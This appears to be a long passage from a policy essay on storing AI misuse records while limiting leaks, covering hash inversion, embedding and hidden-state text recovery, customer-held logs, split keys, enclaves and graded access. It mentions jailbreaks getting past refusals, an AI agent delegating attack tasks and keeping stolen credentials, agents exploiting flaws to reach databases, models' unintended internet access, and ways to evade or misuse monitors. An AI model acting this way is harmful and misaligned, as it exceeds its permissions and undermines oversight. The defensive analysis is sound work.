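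A perceptual match shows that a new picture looks very much like a listed one. The claim that the listed picture was illegal depends on the judgment of whoever listed it, and the match doesn't determine how far a court will rely on that judgment.

### Shared lists and disputed entries

NCMEC and similar organisations maintain lists of hashes of known abuse images and share them with online services. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, compiles such a list from images its analysts have assessed. Companies share hashes of terrorist content through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT).

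NCMEC also runs Take It Down, a service for people who appear in sexual images taken when they were under 18. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, explain that the user's own device computes a PDQ hash and sends only that. The service received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes in 2023. Because the picture never leaves the device, NCMEC can't check it before adding the hash to its list. Someone at a participating service has to check the uploaded image after it matches a hash.

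This is sensible because a match always involves a picture that somebody has just uploaded. If the match is a mistake, a reviewer can see that from the new picture, even if the picture used to make the listed hash no longer exists.

Disputes about whether content should have been listed are harder to settle with only a hash. Suppose a company removes a video as terrorist propaganda, shares its hash and deletes the video six months later, when the EU's preservation period ends. Two months after that, a journalist complains that other services are blocking the same footage in a news report. Reviewers can watch the news report, but they can't see the original post, its caption or the account that posted it, because the hash doesn't include them. The company may have relied on that context when it called the video propaganda.

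A list's operator can reduce this problem by recording with each hash who classified the content, when, under which definition, and whether a second person agreed. If nobody can defend a disputed entry, the operator should probably remove it. For abuse images, police or NCMEC may still hold a copy that can settle the dispute.

People who cannot inspect a list also have to trust whoever compiles it. In 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos on users' devices against a list of hashes of known abuse images. It dropped the plan after critics objected that NCMEC or Apple could add other hashes if a government pressured them or someone compromised their systems.

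### New images and reworded text

Hash lists only match content that somebody has already found, and an image generator makes a new picture each time. The company can hash an abusive picture to find copies of it, but the hash will not help it discover the next one.

The problem is worse for text because a cryptographic hash changes if the user adds even one word, such as "please". A list of hashed prompts would therefore miss almost every dangerous request. Hashes would still catch a jailbreak that people copy word for word, or a known file that somebody uploads again.

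Companies therefore need other derived records for text. An embedding comes closest to a perceptual hash, because passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. If a company discovers a new jailbreak, it could compare its embedding with those of requests from the past year and find earlier requests that tried the same thing in different words. Stored labels cannot support this search, because whoever designed them did not know about the jailbreak.

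The table shows what a company might keep from the flagged biology conversation in Ghent. The sizes are rough, and the details are invented.

| Record | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Category label | "Biology", from a list of 16 | 4 bits |
| Score | 94 out of 100 | 7 bits |
| Cryptographic hash | A code for the exact text | 512 bits |
| Redacted summary | "User got past a refusal and asked how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Model answered in part." | About 800 bits |
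| Embedding | 1,536 numbers | About 49,000 bits |

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a passage of 32 tokens, or roughly 24 English words, takes up at most about 500 bits. A label and a score together hold 11 bits, so no method could recover the passage from them. Nobody would learn about pathogens from a leaked list of names marked "biology, 94", though the list could still ruin the careers of innocent scientists.

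The size of a stored record only sets an upper limit on what a thief could recover from it. The cryptographic hash is large enough to hold the passage, but a thief can only guess at the text. Guessing works well when there are few possibilities, so hashing phone numbers or dates of birth hardly hides them, because a thief can hash every possible value and look for a match.

The summary in the table is safe because it leaves out the science. But a reviewer might include a hazardous detail by mistake, and an automatic summariser could do so thousands of times before anyone noticed.

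### Recovering pictures from perceptual hashes

Take It Down told users on its website that nobody could recreate an image from its hash. Hawkes and colleagues tested this for four perceptual hash functions, including PDQ, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash. They trained an image generator on 1,000 celebrity photos with a graphics card from 2015, then tried to rebuild other celebrities' faces from the hashes of their photos.

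The rebuilt pictures often showed the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and some of the background. Hawkes and colleagues concluded that services should protect perceptual hashes almost as carefully as the images themselves. They wrote to NCMEC twice in the second half of 2023 and had received no reply when they published.

Their similarity scores are less alarming than the pictures. They hashed each rebuilt face and its original, then counted the bits that matched. Two unrelated pictures match on about half of their bits by chance. Averaged over three hashing methods, the faces rebuilt from PhotoDNA codes matched the originals on 74% of bits, those from NeuralHash on 66% and those from PDQ on 60%.

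When faces were rebuilt from PDQ codes and hashed again, the new codes matched the originals in only 55% of bits on average and 69.5% at best. Even the best match differed in 78 of 256 bits, far more than the 31 that the matching rule allows, so PDQ would treat the rebuilt face and the original as different pictures.

Madden and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tried to rebuild handwritten digits, celebrity faces and a varied set of photographs from PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash codes. They failed completely on the varied photographs. They had some success with digits and faces, but only from PhotoDNA, whose 1,152-bit code is by far the longest of the three. Even then, nobody could have recognised the people from the rebuilt faces.

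Their explanation is that digits resemble one another, and so do portraits. A generator trained on portraits has already learned where the eyes go, so it can draw a plausible face from a little information about light and dark. This explains most of the disagreement between the two studies, since Hawkes and colleagues tested only celebrity faces.

Neither team could legally test abuse images, which vary more than celebrity portraits but less than photographs in general. On this evidence, a stolen list of hashes would rarely identify a victim, though it might reveal something about how a picture looked. A thief with better hardware and more training data would do better than Hawkes and colleagues did. Newer image generators may also help. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) reports sharper reconstructions than earlier attacks, although it studied a different kind of hash,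 one learned by a neural network.

The sensible response is to share perceptual hashes only with services that need them, which has very little downside. Madden and colleagues also suggest flipping some of the bits at random, and found that flipping a tenth of them made the rebuilt faces quite different from the originals. But for PDQ that would use up about 26 of the 31 differences the matching rule allows, so the list would recognise fewer edited copies.

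### Recovering text from embeddings

Embeddings leak far more. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to guess a passage from its embedding, compare the guess's embedding with the stolen one, and correct the guess repeatedly. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) reproduced the main results and also recovered some passwords. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to newer commercial models from OpenAI and Mistral, using texts of 60 to 80 characters.

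| Study | Embedding model | Text | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia passages, 32 tokens | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI, older model | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 61% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI, older model | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI, newer model | Health-related requests | 47% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI, newer model | General requests | 25% |
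| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI, newer model | Snippets of code | 10% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Mistral | Health-related requests | 32% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Mistral | Snippets of code | 7% |

An attacker could probably do better than the 2026 figures. Elaasar and Lopes used a quick search, and in the 2023 experiments a more thorough search raised the rate for OpenAI's older model from 15% to 61%. The rate for health questions may be high partly because many begin with the same few words, which makes them predictable.

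The rate of exact recovery also understates the loss of privacy. Morris and colleagues tested their method on short extracts from clinical notes, to which other researchers had added fake patient names. The method recovered only 26% of the extracts exactly, but 89% of the full names.

Hazardous detail seems harder to recover than names. The method was least accurate on specific medical terminology, and its exact recovery rate fell sharply as texts got longer. A clinical note with a misspelt drug still reveals who the patient is, whereas a weapon protocol with a wrong quantity may not work. A thief with one embedding of a four-page answer would therefore learn what the answer was about but probably not how to follow it. However, companies often split long texts into short passages and embed each one to make searches more precise. The thief would then have a series of short passages, the length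 at which recovery works best.

Every reconstruction method reviewed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) required more than the stolen embeddings. The thief also needed either access to the embedding model or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings. A company that built its own embedding model and never let outsiders use it would therefore be safer than one that used a commercial model, but it would still be vulnerable to an employee with access to both the model and the stored embeddings.

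Companies can also blur embeddings. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount of random noise cut the quality of the recovered text to 13% of its former level and made searches only 2% worse. Seputis and Langerak had similar success with a simpler method, rounding the numbers in the embeddings more coarsely. But both teams tested these defences against an attack that was not designed to overcome them. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attack that first tries to remove the noise, so a company should not count on blurred embeddings staying safe for years.

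As a language model reads a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A company might store these hidden states because a misuse classifier can use them directly as input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for standard models, two different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state. The final hidden state therefore contains enough information to identify the prompt.

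They then recovered 100 out of 100 prompts exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, an old, small model. Each prompt was 20 tokens long, and recovery took 28 seconds on average. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different method on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts. Both methods need a copy of the model and the hidden state for every token, which a thief who stole only the logs would not have.

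Many large models send each token to a few of their specialised parts, known as experts, and even a record of which experts were used can be enough to reconstruct the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from that record alone. An engineer could easily save it, thinking it was harmless performance data.

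A company therefore misleads people if it says it has deleted a conversation but still holds the embeddings or hidden states. It should protect them as it protects the text, and delete them when it deletes the text. They then lose much of their advantage as a substitute, and the records that are clearly safer than the content are labels, scores, careful summaries and cryptographic hashes.

### Matching without revealing either side

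SecureDNA, a free system launched in 2022 to screen orders for synthetic DNA, shows how much people can do with hashes alone. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist manufacturers, who need to check that an order contains nothing from a dangerous pathogen. The order may be a trade secret, and a complete list of hazards would help an attacker, so SecureDNA uses hashes to compare the order with the list without revealing either.

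Ordinary hashes would not be enough. Dangerous sequences must be caught even in short pieces, and anyone could hash huge numbers of possible pieces until they found the ones on the list. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe a solution in which the hash also depends on a secret key that neither side holds:

1. The manufacturer's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, the smallest 30 DNA letters long.
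2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to a group of key servers.
3. The key servers apply the secret key without being able to see the piece. Each server holds only a share of the key, and several must cooperate.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a keyed hash of the piece.
5. It sends the keyed hashes to a database that holds hashes of known hazards made with the same key.
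6. The database reports any matches and returns a signed, dated certificate that it checked this number of pieces against this version of the list.

The key servers limit how many pieces anyone can submit, so an attacker can't discover the list by trying everything. In a test on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders, more than 99% of the sequences passed. Every sequence the system refused was closely related to a listed hazard.

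In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found that the servers could not verify who was querying them. If one of the servers was corrupt, an attacker could have used this flaw to get around the limit. The reviewers did not break the cryptography, and the developers fixed the flaw in a later version. The developers also told the reviewers that keeping the list secret mattered less than keeping orders secret, because most of the hazards are already public.

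SecureDNA works because exact matching suits DNA. A dangerous gene can vary only so much before it stops working, and the designers add many likely variants to the list in advance. Nobody could list every way to phrase a dangerous question, so AI companies can't screen conversations this way.

Companies could use this technique for content that repeats. Two companies could find out whether they had both banned the same payment card or seen the same malicious file, without showing each other the rest of their records. Hawkes and colleagues recommend a related technique for Take It Down, so that services would learn only the hashes of pictures they already store. A certificate that lets a manufacturer prove it screened an order without revealing the order might be equally useful. An AI company could give an auditor the same kind of proof that it had checked every uploaded image against a list.

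### Proving later what the company held

A company can also use a hash to commit to a record that it can't yet publish, which is called a hash commitment. It publishes the hash now and the record later, and anyone can then hash the record to confirm that it hasn't changed.

Anthropic uses hash commitments for software flaws that its models find. The details would help attackers until the software is fixed, and more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic described the early findings of its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. Each entry starts with only a hash of the finding and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity after telling the software's maintainers about it, and the project's name when the agreed period of secrecy ends. The hash of a withdrawn entry stays on the page, so Anthropic can't quietly remove its mistakes.

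The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic notes that the dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider who saved a copy of the page could prove that a hash existed by the day they saved it, but without such a copy they have to trust the company's dates.

The same method would suit misuse records. Suppose the company in the Ghent case had published a hash of the flagged conversation on the day its reviewer read it. If investigators asked for the conversation 18 months later, after an attack, they could confirm that nobody had since removed an embarrassing answer. For short records, such as a label, the company would have to add a long random number before hashing, so that nobody could guess the record and check the guess against the hash.

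A commitment can't show that the log was complete, since a company could leave out the worst conversation before computing any hashes. It also can't show that the reviewer's judgment was right. If the company has deleted the conversation, the hash is almost worthless because there is nothing left to compare it with.

With hash commitments, someone still has to keep the original, but it doesn't have to be the AI company. A bank with zero data retention could store its own conversations while the AI company stores only the hashes, and an appeal could then rely on the bank's copy. This works as long as the customer wants the record to survive, but an attacker with the same arrangement would delete the only copy.

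## The case for giving custody to someone else

One party can detect misuse while another holds the evidence, just as a shop can hire a security firm to watch its cameras but keep the recordings itself. Under escrow, the AI company would supply the detection software, and another party would store the prompts and answers and release them only on agreed conditions. The company would then have no store of conversations for its staff to browse or a thief to copy, but investigators could still get the content if they needed it.

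Anthropic and OpenAI both announced systems like this in the late summer of 2026, and both gave custody to the customer. This suits a bank whose key was stolen, but it works badly if the customer is planning the attack.

### Who could hold the content

For abuse images, NCMEC already acts as a clearing house. It receives reports from many companies, so it can connect two reports about the same person that neither company could have connected alone. But it sees only what companies have already found. A US company also has to keep its own copy for a year after reporting, so it still has to run a secure store.

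A similar body for biological and cyber misuse might spot an attacker who asks one company's model for half of a plan and another's for the rest. It would also gather the industry's most dangerous conversations in one place, already sorted by people who knew what to look for. By Bostrom's reasoning about well-organised records, thieves would want that store more than any single company's.

A government body could employ scientists with the clearance to judge whether a pathogen protocol would work, and it could act on what they found. But if the state stores a month of everybody's conversations, the police no longer have to ask an outside company for them. A German hospital is also unlikely to let an American agency keep its records. Government custody is easier to defend once prosecutors have charged someone and a judge supervises access. American courts already rely on it for abuse images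 during criminal trials.

The customer often already has the content. A bank that builds a tool on Claude can log its own requests, so making the bank the custodian adds few new copies. The bank also knows things the AI company doesn't, such as whether a user whose questions look like an attacker's is a security tester it hired. But the bank may not want to find out, or tell anyone, that its own staff did something wrong.

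It is also possible to divide the key to the records among several holders, so that nobody can open them alone.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, 2026, as a replacement for storing eligible customers' data itself for 30 days. It opened a public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes most of the process:

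1. An employee or a program at the customer sends a request to Claude. Automated safeguards screen it on its own, as they already did under zero data retention (ZDR).
2. The prompt and the answer go to storage in the customer's own cloud account. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
3. The customer encrypts the data with its own keys, decides who may open it and sets up a log of who did.
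4. An automated monitor reads a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone is using stolen credentials.
5. If the monitor finds a threatening pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer collects it from its storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software that handles its other security alerts.
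6. The customer's own security staff investigate. They can open the conversations in their own store if they need to.

A check on single requests can miss some attacks. Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The monitor also looks for agents that go beyond what their users wanted, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. The customer is the victim in that case, so it has a strong reason to review the alert properly.

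On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitor instead of Anthropic, and the data never leaves that provider's environment. If the bank uses Bedrock, it holds the logs, Amazon runs the monitor, and Anthropic's staff handle neither.

Customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for any of these, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading and moving the data. The customer also has to pay staff to read the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out to security managers.

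The same article noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the length of the rolling window. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, customers will have to keep the data for the same 30 days as before, but the monitor might not read all 30 days together. An attacker who knew it read a week at a time could work more slowly.

Under the June rule, Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on retained conversations, but it could still use them to train misuse classifiers. EFS rules out both uses. If the monitor catches a new kind of attack at a bank, Anthropic can't use the conversation as a training example. Its engineers would have to write an imitation from whatever the bank chose to tell them, and the imitation might leave out the feature that made the attack hard to catch.

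### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. It also looks for patterns across related requests. The content can stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or OpenAI can store it, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI was still developing the second option in August.

OpenAI's design differs from Anthropic's mainly in what the AI company learns. When OpenAI's monitor finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't open the conversation except under the existing exception for suspected abuse images. The customer can share the content to appeal or help with an investigation. Anthropic's announcement describes flags going to the customer and does not mention a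 copy for Anthropic.

| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations sit | The customer's cloud account | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage |
| Who controls the keys | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer |
| What the customer receives | A Safety Case without prompts or responses | The full alert |
| What the AI company's staff receive | No conversation content | The alert's category and severity |
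| Who can review the conversation | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI if the customer shares it |

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the August preview, Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research described a dispute about evidence, in which Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case evidence and the vendor to hold the alert. Within weeks, Anthropic had also moved the case evidence to the customer. Gogia also said that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* promises that its systems will discard the data after analysing it and keep only narrow signals of abuse, so most of the stored information has to be in the customer's log.

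OpenAI promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that until the paper appeared, outsiders could not check the central claim that the system traces patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the conversations. OpenAI included the system in Private Intelligence, a set of privacy features for businesses that it introduced at its developer conference on September 29. Two November articles on Private Intelligence, Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) and 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), draw on OpenAI's product page and its chief executive's announcement, and neither cites a white paper.

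### What the software can still read

Both companies promise that their employees can't see the conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objected in early September that this promise doesn't cover the companies' systems. To scan a conversation, a program has to decrypt and read it, wherever it is stored. Neither company had explained how this would work or published an independent audit of its design. In late November, Faisal still described independent verification as the real test to come.

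In one existing OpenAI product, customers control a key through envelope encryption: one key encrypts the data, and a second key, held in the customer's key service, encrypts the first. According to OpenAI's *ekm technical faq*, the customer has to give OpenAI permission to encrypt and decrypt with the second key. The customer can lock OpenAI out by withdrawing that permission, but until then OpenAI's systems can read the data. Private Safety Processing may work differently, but any monitor needs some access of this kind, and a customer who can lock out the company can also lock out the monitor.

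The companies' replies mostly concern which people can read the content. OpenAI promises that its staff have no copy of the customer's keys. Under EFS, only automated monitoring systems on the provider's side can reach the content, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers can't review it. These measures deal well with the complaint of banks and law firms that the wrong people might read privileged documents. They protect less against a thief who takes over the monitor, or a government that orders the company to change what the monitor looks for.

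It is also unclear whether a court could make the AI company produce logs stored on a customer's servers if the AI company were sued, and neither company has addressed the question. American courts can order a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". The AI company would argue that it has none of these, and a plaintiff would reply that the company's software reads the logs every day. The plaintiff could also demand the logs directly from the customer, so moving them changes who has to answer the demand but doesn't stop the plaintiff from seeking them.

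### When the customer is the attacker

Custody by the customer works well when a criminal has stolen a bank's API key. The bank wants to catch the thief, so it will cancel the key and investigate when the monitor alerts it.

But if criminals set up their own company and qualify for the same arrangement, the monitor sends its Safety Case to the people carrying out the attack, who then know to be more careful. They also control the logs and can delete them. A similar problem arises inside an honest company if the attacker works on the security team that reads the alerts.

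OpenAI's design handles this better, because OpenAI also learns of the alert and can close the account. But OpenAI has to act on a category and a severity without seeing the conversation, and an honest security firm could trigger the same alert. The firm can send OpenAI its logs and explain. If its contracts forbid that, it may lose access even though it did nothing wrong.

The AI company could reduce the risk by restricting these arrangements to customers it has checked, and both companies do limit them to eligible organisations. It could also keep a hash of each exchange, so that customers can't edit their logs undetected before an appeal, and treat missing logs as an alert. These precautions wouldn't recover a conversation that the attacker had deleted, but they would make the deletion obvious.

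Separate stores may also hide attacks that involve several customers. If an attacker spreads eight suspicious questions across keys stolen from four companies, and the monitor reads each company's store separately, no store holds enough of the questions to trigger an alert, so there would be no alerts to compare. Connecting the questions would require carrying information between customers' stores, which many of these customers want to prevent.

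Customer custody doesn't work well for consumer accounts. Axios reported that OpenAI's system does not cover its consumer ChatGPT plans, and EFS is for enterprises. Someone planning an attack from a personal account couldn't be trusted to keep the evidence. So the companies are handing custody to the enterprise customers they know best and keeping it for anonymous accounts. Anyone arguing for another custodian for those accounts also has to address how to handle the most dangerous records.

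### Splitting a key five ways

For those accounts, the AI company could encrypt each flagged conversation and divide the key among several holders. With the Ghent conversation about a pathogen, for example, it could keep one share and give one each to an auditor, a biosecurity laboratory, a privacy regulator and a retired judge. Opening the record would require at least three of the five shares.

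The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not. If the key is 42, for example, the company picks two random numbers, such as 7 and 3, and uses them to form the curve *y* = 42 + 7*x* + 3*x*². Each holder gets one point on the curve.

| Holder | *x* | Share (*y*) |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | 1 | 52 |
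| Auditor | 2 | 68 |
| Laboratory | 3 | 90 |
| Regulator | 4 | 118 |
| Judge | 5 | 152 |

The key is the height of the curve at *x* = 0. The first three holders can calculate it as 3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42. The auditor, the laboratory and the regulator use different multipliers and get the same answer: 6 × 68 − 8 × 90 + 3 × 118 = 42. The company and the auditor can't do it by themselves. If the key is 42, the laboratory's share must be 90; if the key is 43, it must be 91, and they can't tell which is right. (With ordinary whole numbers they could work out that the key is even. Real systems prevent this by doing the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number.)

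Requiring three of five shares also protects against accidents. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance per year of letting a thief copy its share and a 5% chance per year of losing it, and these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can open the record | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five of five | 0.00003% | 23% |

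The independence assumption is optimistic. If all five keep their shares with the same cloud provider, one break-in there could expose them all. Somebody also has to encrypt the conversation, and the others must trust the company to delete its original. Once three holders open a record, whoever reads it can copy it, so each conversation should have a separate key.

Split keys suit an archive much better than live monitoring, since a company can't get permission from three organisations before checking every request. They are also slow in an emergency. The Florida woman sent her messages over a weekend, when a company might have struggled to find a judge and a regulator in time. A sensible compromise would let the company's investigators read a flagged conversation for a week or so before it is sealed. This would cover most urgent referrals and still protect the record for the months or years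 when it is kept mainly for an appeal or an investigation.

### Apple's threshold

Apple's abandoned 2021 plan to check photos for known abuse images used similar mathematics, but the shares came from the photos themselves. When a user uploaded a photo to iCloud, the phone would attach an encrypted voucher with the result of comparing the photo against a list of known images. Each matching photo's voucher would contribute one share of a key for that account. Apple would not be able to open any vouchers until the account reached a threshold, planned at about 30 matches. A reviewer could then see low-resolution copies of the matching photos, and no others, before Apple reported the user to NCMEC.

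Apple paused the plan within weeks and dropped it in December 2022. The threshold did not address critics' worry that someone could tamper with the list. If a government had added 30 protest photos, the cryptography would have just as reliably unlocked the accounts of people who had them. Apple later gave related reasons for its decision, arguing that scanning privately stored data would create new openings for thieves and could lead to wider surveillance.

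An AI company could copy the idea and make a user's conversations readable only after a certain number of flags, so that neither staff nor outside key-holders would have to decide whom to investigate. But misuse classifiers are probably too inaccurate for this. A hash list that wrongly matches one photo in a million will practically never produce 30 false matches for a person with 10,000 photos. With a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of requests, an innocent engineer who sends 1,000 requests can expect ten false flags and has about an 87% chance of reaching a threshold of seven. Raising the threshold would protect the engineer, but a user who obtained a weapon protocol with a single request would not reach it, and that conversation would stay unreadable.

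### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

Secure enclaves partly address the objection that software must still read the data, because the machine's operator can't look inside them. Remote attestation lets a customer verify which program an enclave is running before sending it any data.

jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, describe how this works in solstone, a journaling app that can send work to a rented machine in Microsoft's cloud. The app first asks the machine for signed evidence. It checks the chip maker AMD's signature on a report from the processor, a fresh statement of what software the machine started with, and separate evidence from the Nvidia graphics chip. It compares these with values built into the app's open-source code and refuses processors whose firmware is too old. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The company can't change which values the app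 accepts without visibly releasing a new version to everyone.

These checks show that a genuine chip is running the expected program, but not that the program is safe. A program designed to send a copy of every conversation to a third party would still pass attestation if it was the expected one, so somebody has to inspect the code. An AI company can't publish its misuse monitor, because attackers could practise against it until they found requests that it missed. It could let an independent auditor inspect the monitor and publish a hash of the approved version. But the company will want to update the monitor whenever attackers find a new trick, and every update changes the hash. Either the auditor has to review every update, or customers have to accept versions that nobody outside the company has checked.

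Limiting what the program can send out would make this less worrying. Suppose each alert can contain only one of 16 categories and one of four severities, which is 6 bits. A 24-word passage is about 500 bits, so a dishonest monitor would need about 84 alerts to smuggle it out, and the customer would probably notice. A free-text summary would be more helpful to investigators, but a single summary could contain the whole passage.

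Customers also have to trust the hardware. Researchers have broken protections of this kind by attaching equipment to a machine's memory. This requires physical access, which the owner of the data centre has. An enclave therefore protects well against a curious employee or a remote thief, but less well against an operator determined to cheat.

On November 25, OpenAI began testing Private Inference, which runs the model itself in enclaves, with a small group of customers. Prompts and answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, and in theory even OpenAI's engineers can't read them during a query. 凤凰网 reported that the feature was still in alpha testing, with no published price. OpenAI lists it separately from Private Safety Processing, so customers that use that monitor don't necessarily use Private Inference.

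Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, regards much of this as unfinished. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, Tetali argues that encryption, confidential computing (processing data in enclaves) and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali also lists the difficulties: where to draw the boundary of trust, operational trade-offs, appeals, incidents and software updates.

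Incidents may be the hardest of these. If a faulty update flagged a hundred innocent corporate customers overnight, engineers would normally read a few of the conversations to find the cause. With a sealed monitor, they would have to ask the customers for examples, and some could not legally send any. The company could give a few people emergency access, but then it could no longer tell customers that nobody can see inside the monitor.

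## The case for one store with graded access

Under graded access, the AI company keeps complete flagged conversations in one store but shows each employee only as much as their job requires. Most employees see a label or a summary. A few can open a working weapon protocol, and the system records every time they do. Unlike a sealed monitor, this arrangement lets staff read a conversation in an emergency. It also keeps evidence that deletion would destroy.

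Supporters also see graded access as a way to control copies. Investigators, engineers and lawyers may all want the same dangerous conversation. If each team saves its own copy, the company loses track of the copies, and deleting the original no longer removes the hazard.

### One store or several

If five teams each hold a complete copy of the company's hazardous conversations, and thieves have a 2% chance per year of breaking into each copy, the chance that at least one leaks in a given year is 9.6%. A single store with the same protection has a 2% chance. It would be a more obvious target, but its yearly risk would have to rise almost fivefold before five copies were safer.

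The result changes if each team holds a different fifth of the records. Thieves would take 2% of the material per year on average, the same as from a single store, but they would rarely get more than a fifth at once. The case for one store then depends on its other advantages. The company can spend all five teams' security budgets on protecting it, and investigators can connect conversations that would otherwise be stored separately. The company can also encrypt each level of severity with a separate key, so that a thief who reaches the summaries doesn't get the protocols.

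### How a graded store works

The first step is to sort stored answers by how dangerous they are rather than by subject, because most conversations about pathogens are harmless. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends that models refuse one category of content to everyone except researchers who are checking that developers have filtered it out of the training data. Verified scientists could see a second category if their institutions oversee them, and anyone could see the rest. Content on some especially dangerous pathogens and toxins would stay restricted even for verified researchers. An AI company could sort its stored answers in a similar way.

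Graded access is difficult because someone has to read a conversation to find out how dangerous it is. Suppose a company gets 1,000 flags a day, of which ten are severe. If every flag starts at the top level, the few people with that access must read all 1,000. If a classifier sorts the flags first, catches nine of the ten severe ones and wrongly sends up 5% of the rest, they read about 59. But one severe conversation a day then goes to the larger team that handles ordinary cases, so those reviewers need a quick way to send it up.

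The company also has to vet the people who read the records. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) borrows from banks' rules against money laundering, which combine an identity check at the start with monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can catch gradual misuse that an identity check would miss, but it can't show who was responsible without one. The proposal concerns scientists who use biological AI models, but the same reasoning applies to a company's own reviewers, since a background check at hiring reveals little about what someone will do three years later.

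Limiting the number of readers greatly reduces the risk of theft. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing something, the yearly chance of a theft is 18% with 200 readers and 0.8% with eight. If a second reader had to approve each opening and checked every request properly, the risk could fall to about 0.003%, because two of the eight would have to be dishonest. If busy approvers let through half of the improper requests, the risk falls only to 0.4%, and a dishonest reader who is refused can try again.

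View-only tools display a record without letting the reader download or copy it. A reader can still photograph the screen, but bulk theft is slower, especially with a daily limit. At 30 records a day, a thief using a reviewer's account would need about 243 days to take the 7,300 hazardous exchanges in the earlier model of a two-year store. But the thief could take the worst 30 on the first day, so the limit at the top level should be very low.

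Investigators can also answer many questions without opening a conversation. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) describes trusted research environments, such as OpenSAFELY in England, which health researchers use. Approved users run their code where the data is held and receive only results that have been checked. An investigator could use the same method to search a misuse store for a known jailbreak and get back a list of accounts. The paper also suggests storing derived features, such as embeddings, instead of raw genetic sequences where possible. That would work poorly for conversations, because researchers have recovered a lot of text from embeddings.

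An access log records each time someone opens a file. To make tampering visible, the company can include a hash of each entry in the next one. Anyone who deletes Tuesday's entry then has to recalculate all the later ones, and an outsider who already holds Friday's hash will notice the change. The files also need encryption, because the log can't record someone who bypasses it, such as an engineer who copies the disk.

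Somebody also has to check the log. Anthropic held records of its models' unintended internet access long before it looked through them and found the break-ins. Software can do some of this by looking for unusual behaviour, without reading the conversations. Bloomfield and colleagues give the examples of a user who suddenly downloads far more than usual, connects from an unexpected country or makes suspicious downloads a week before leaving a job. They also propose decoys, fake records that no legitimate task should lead to, so that the company has good reason to question a reviewer who opens one.

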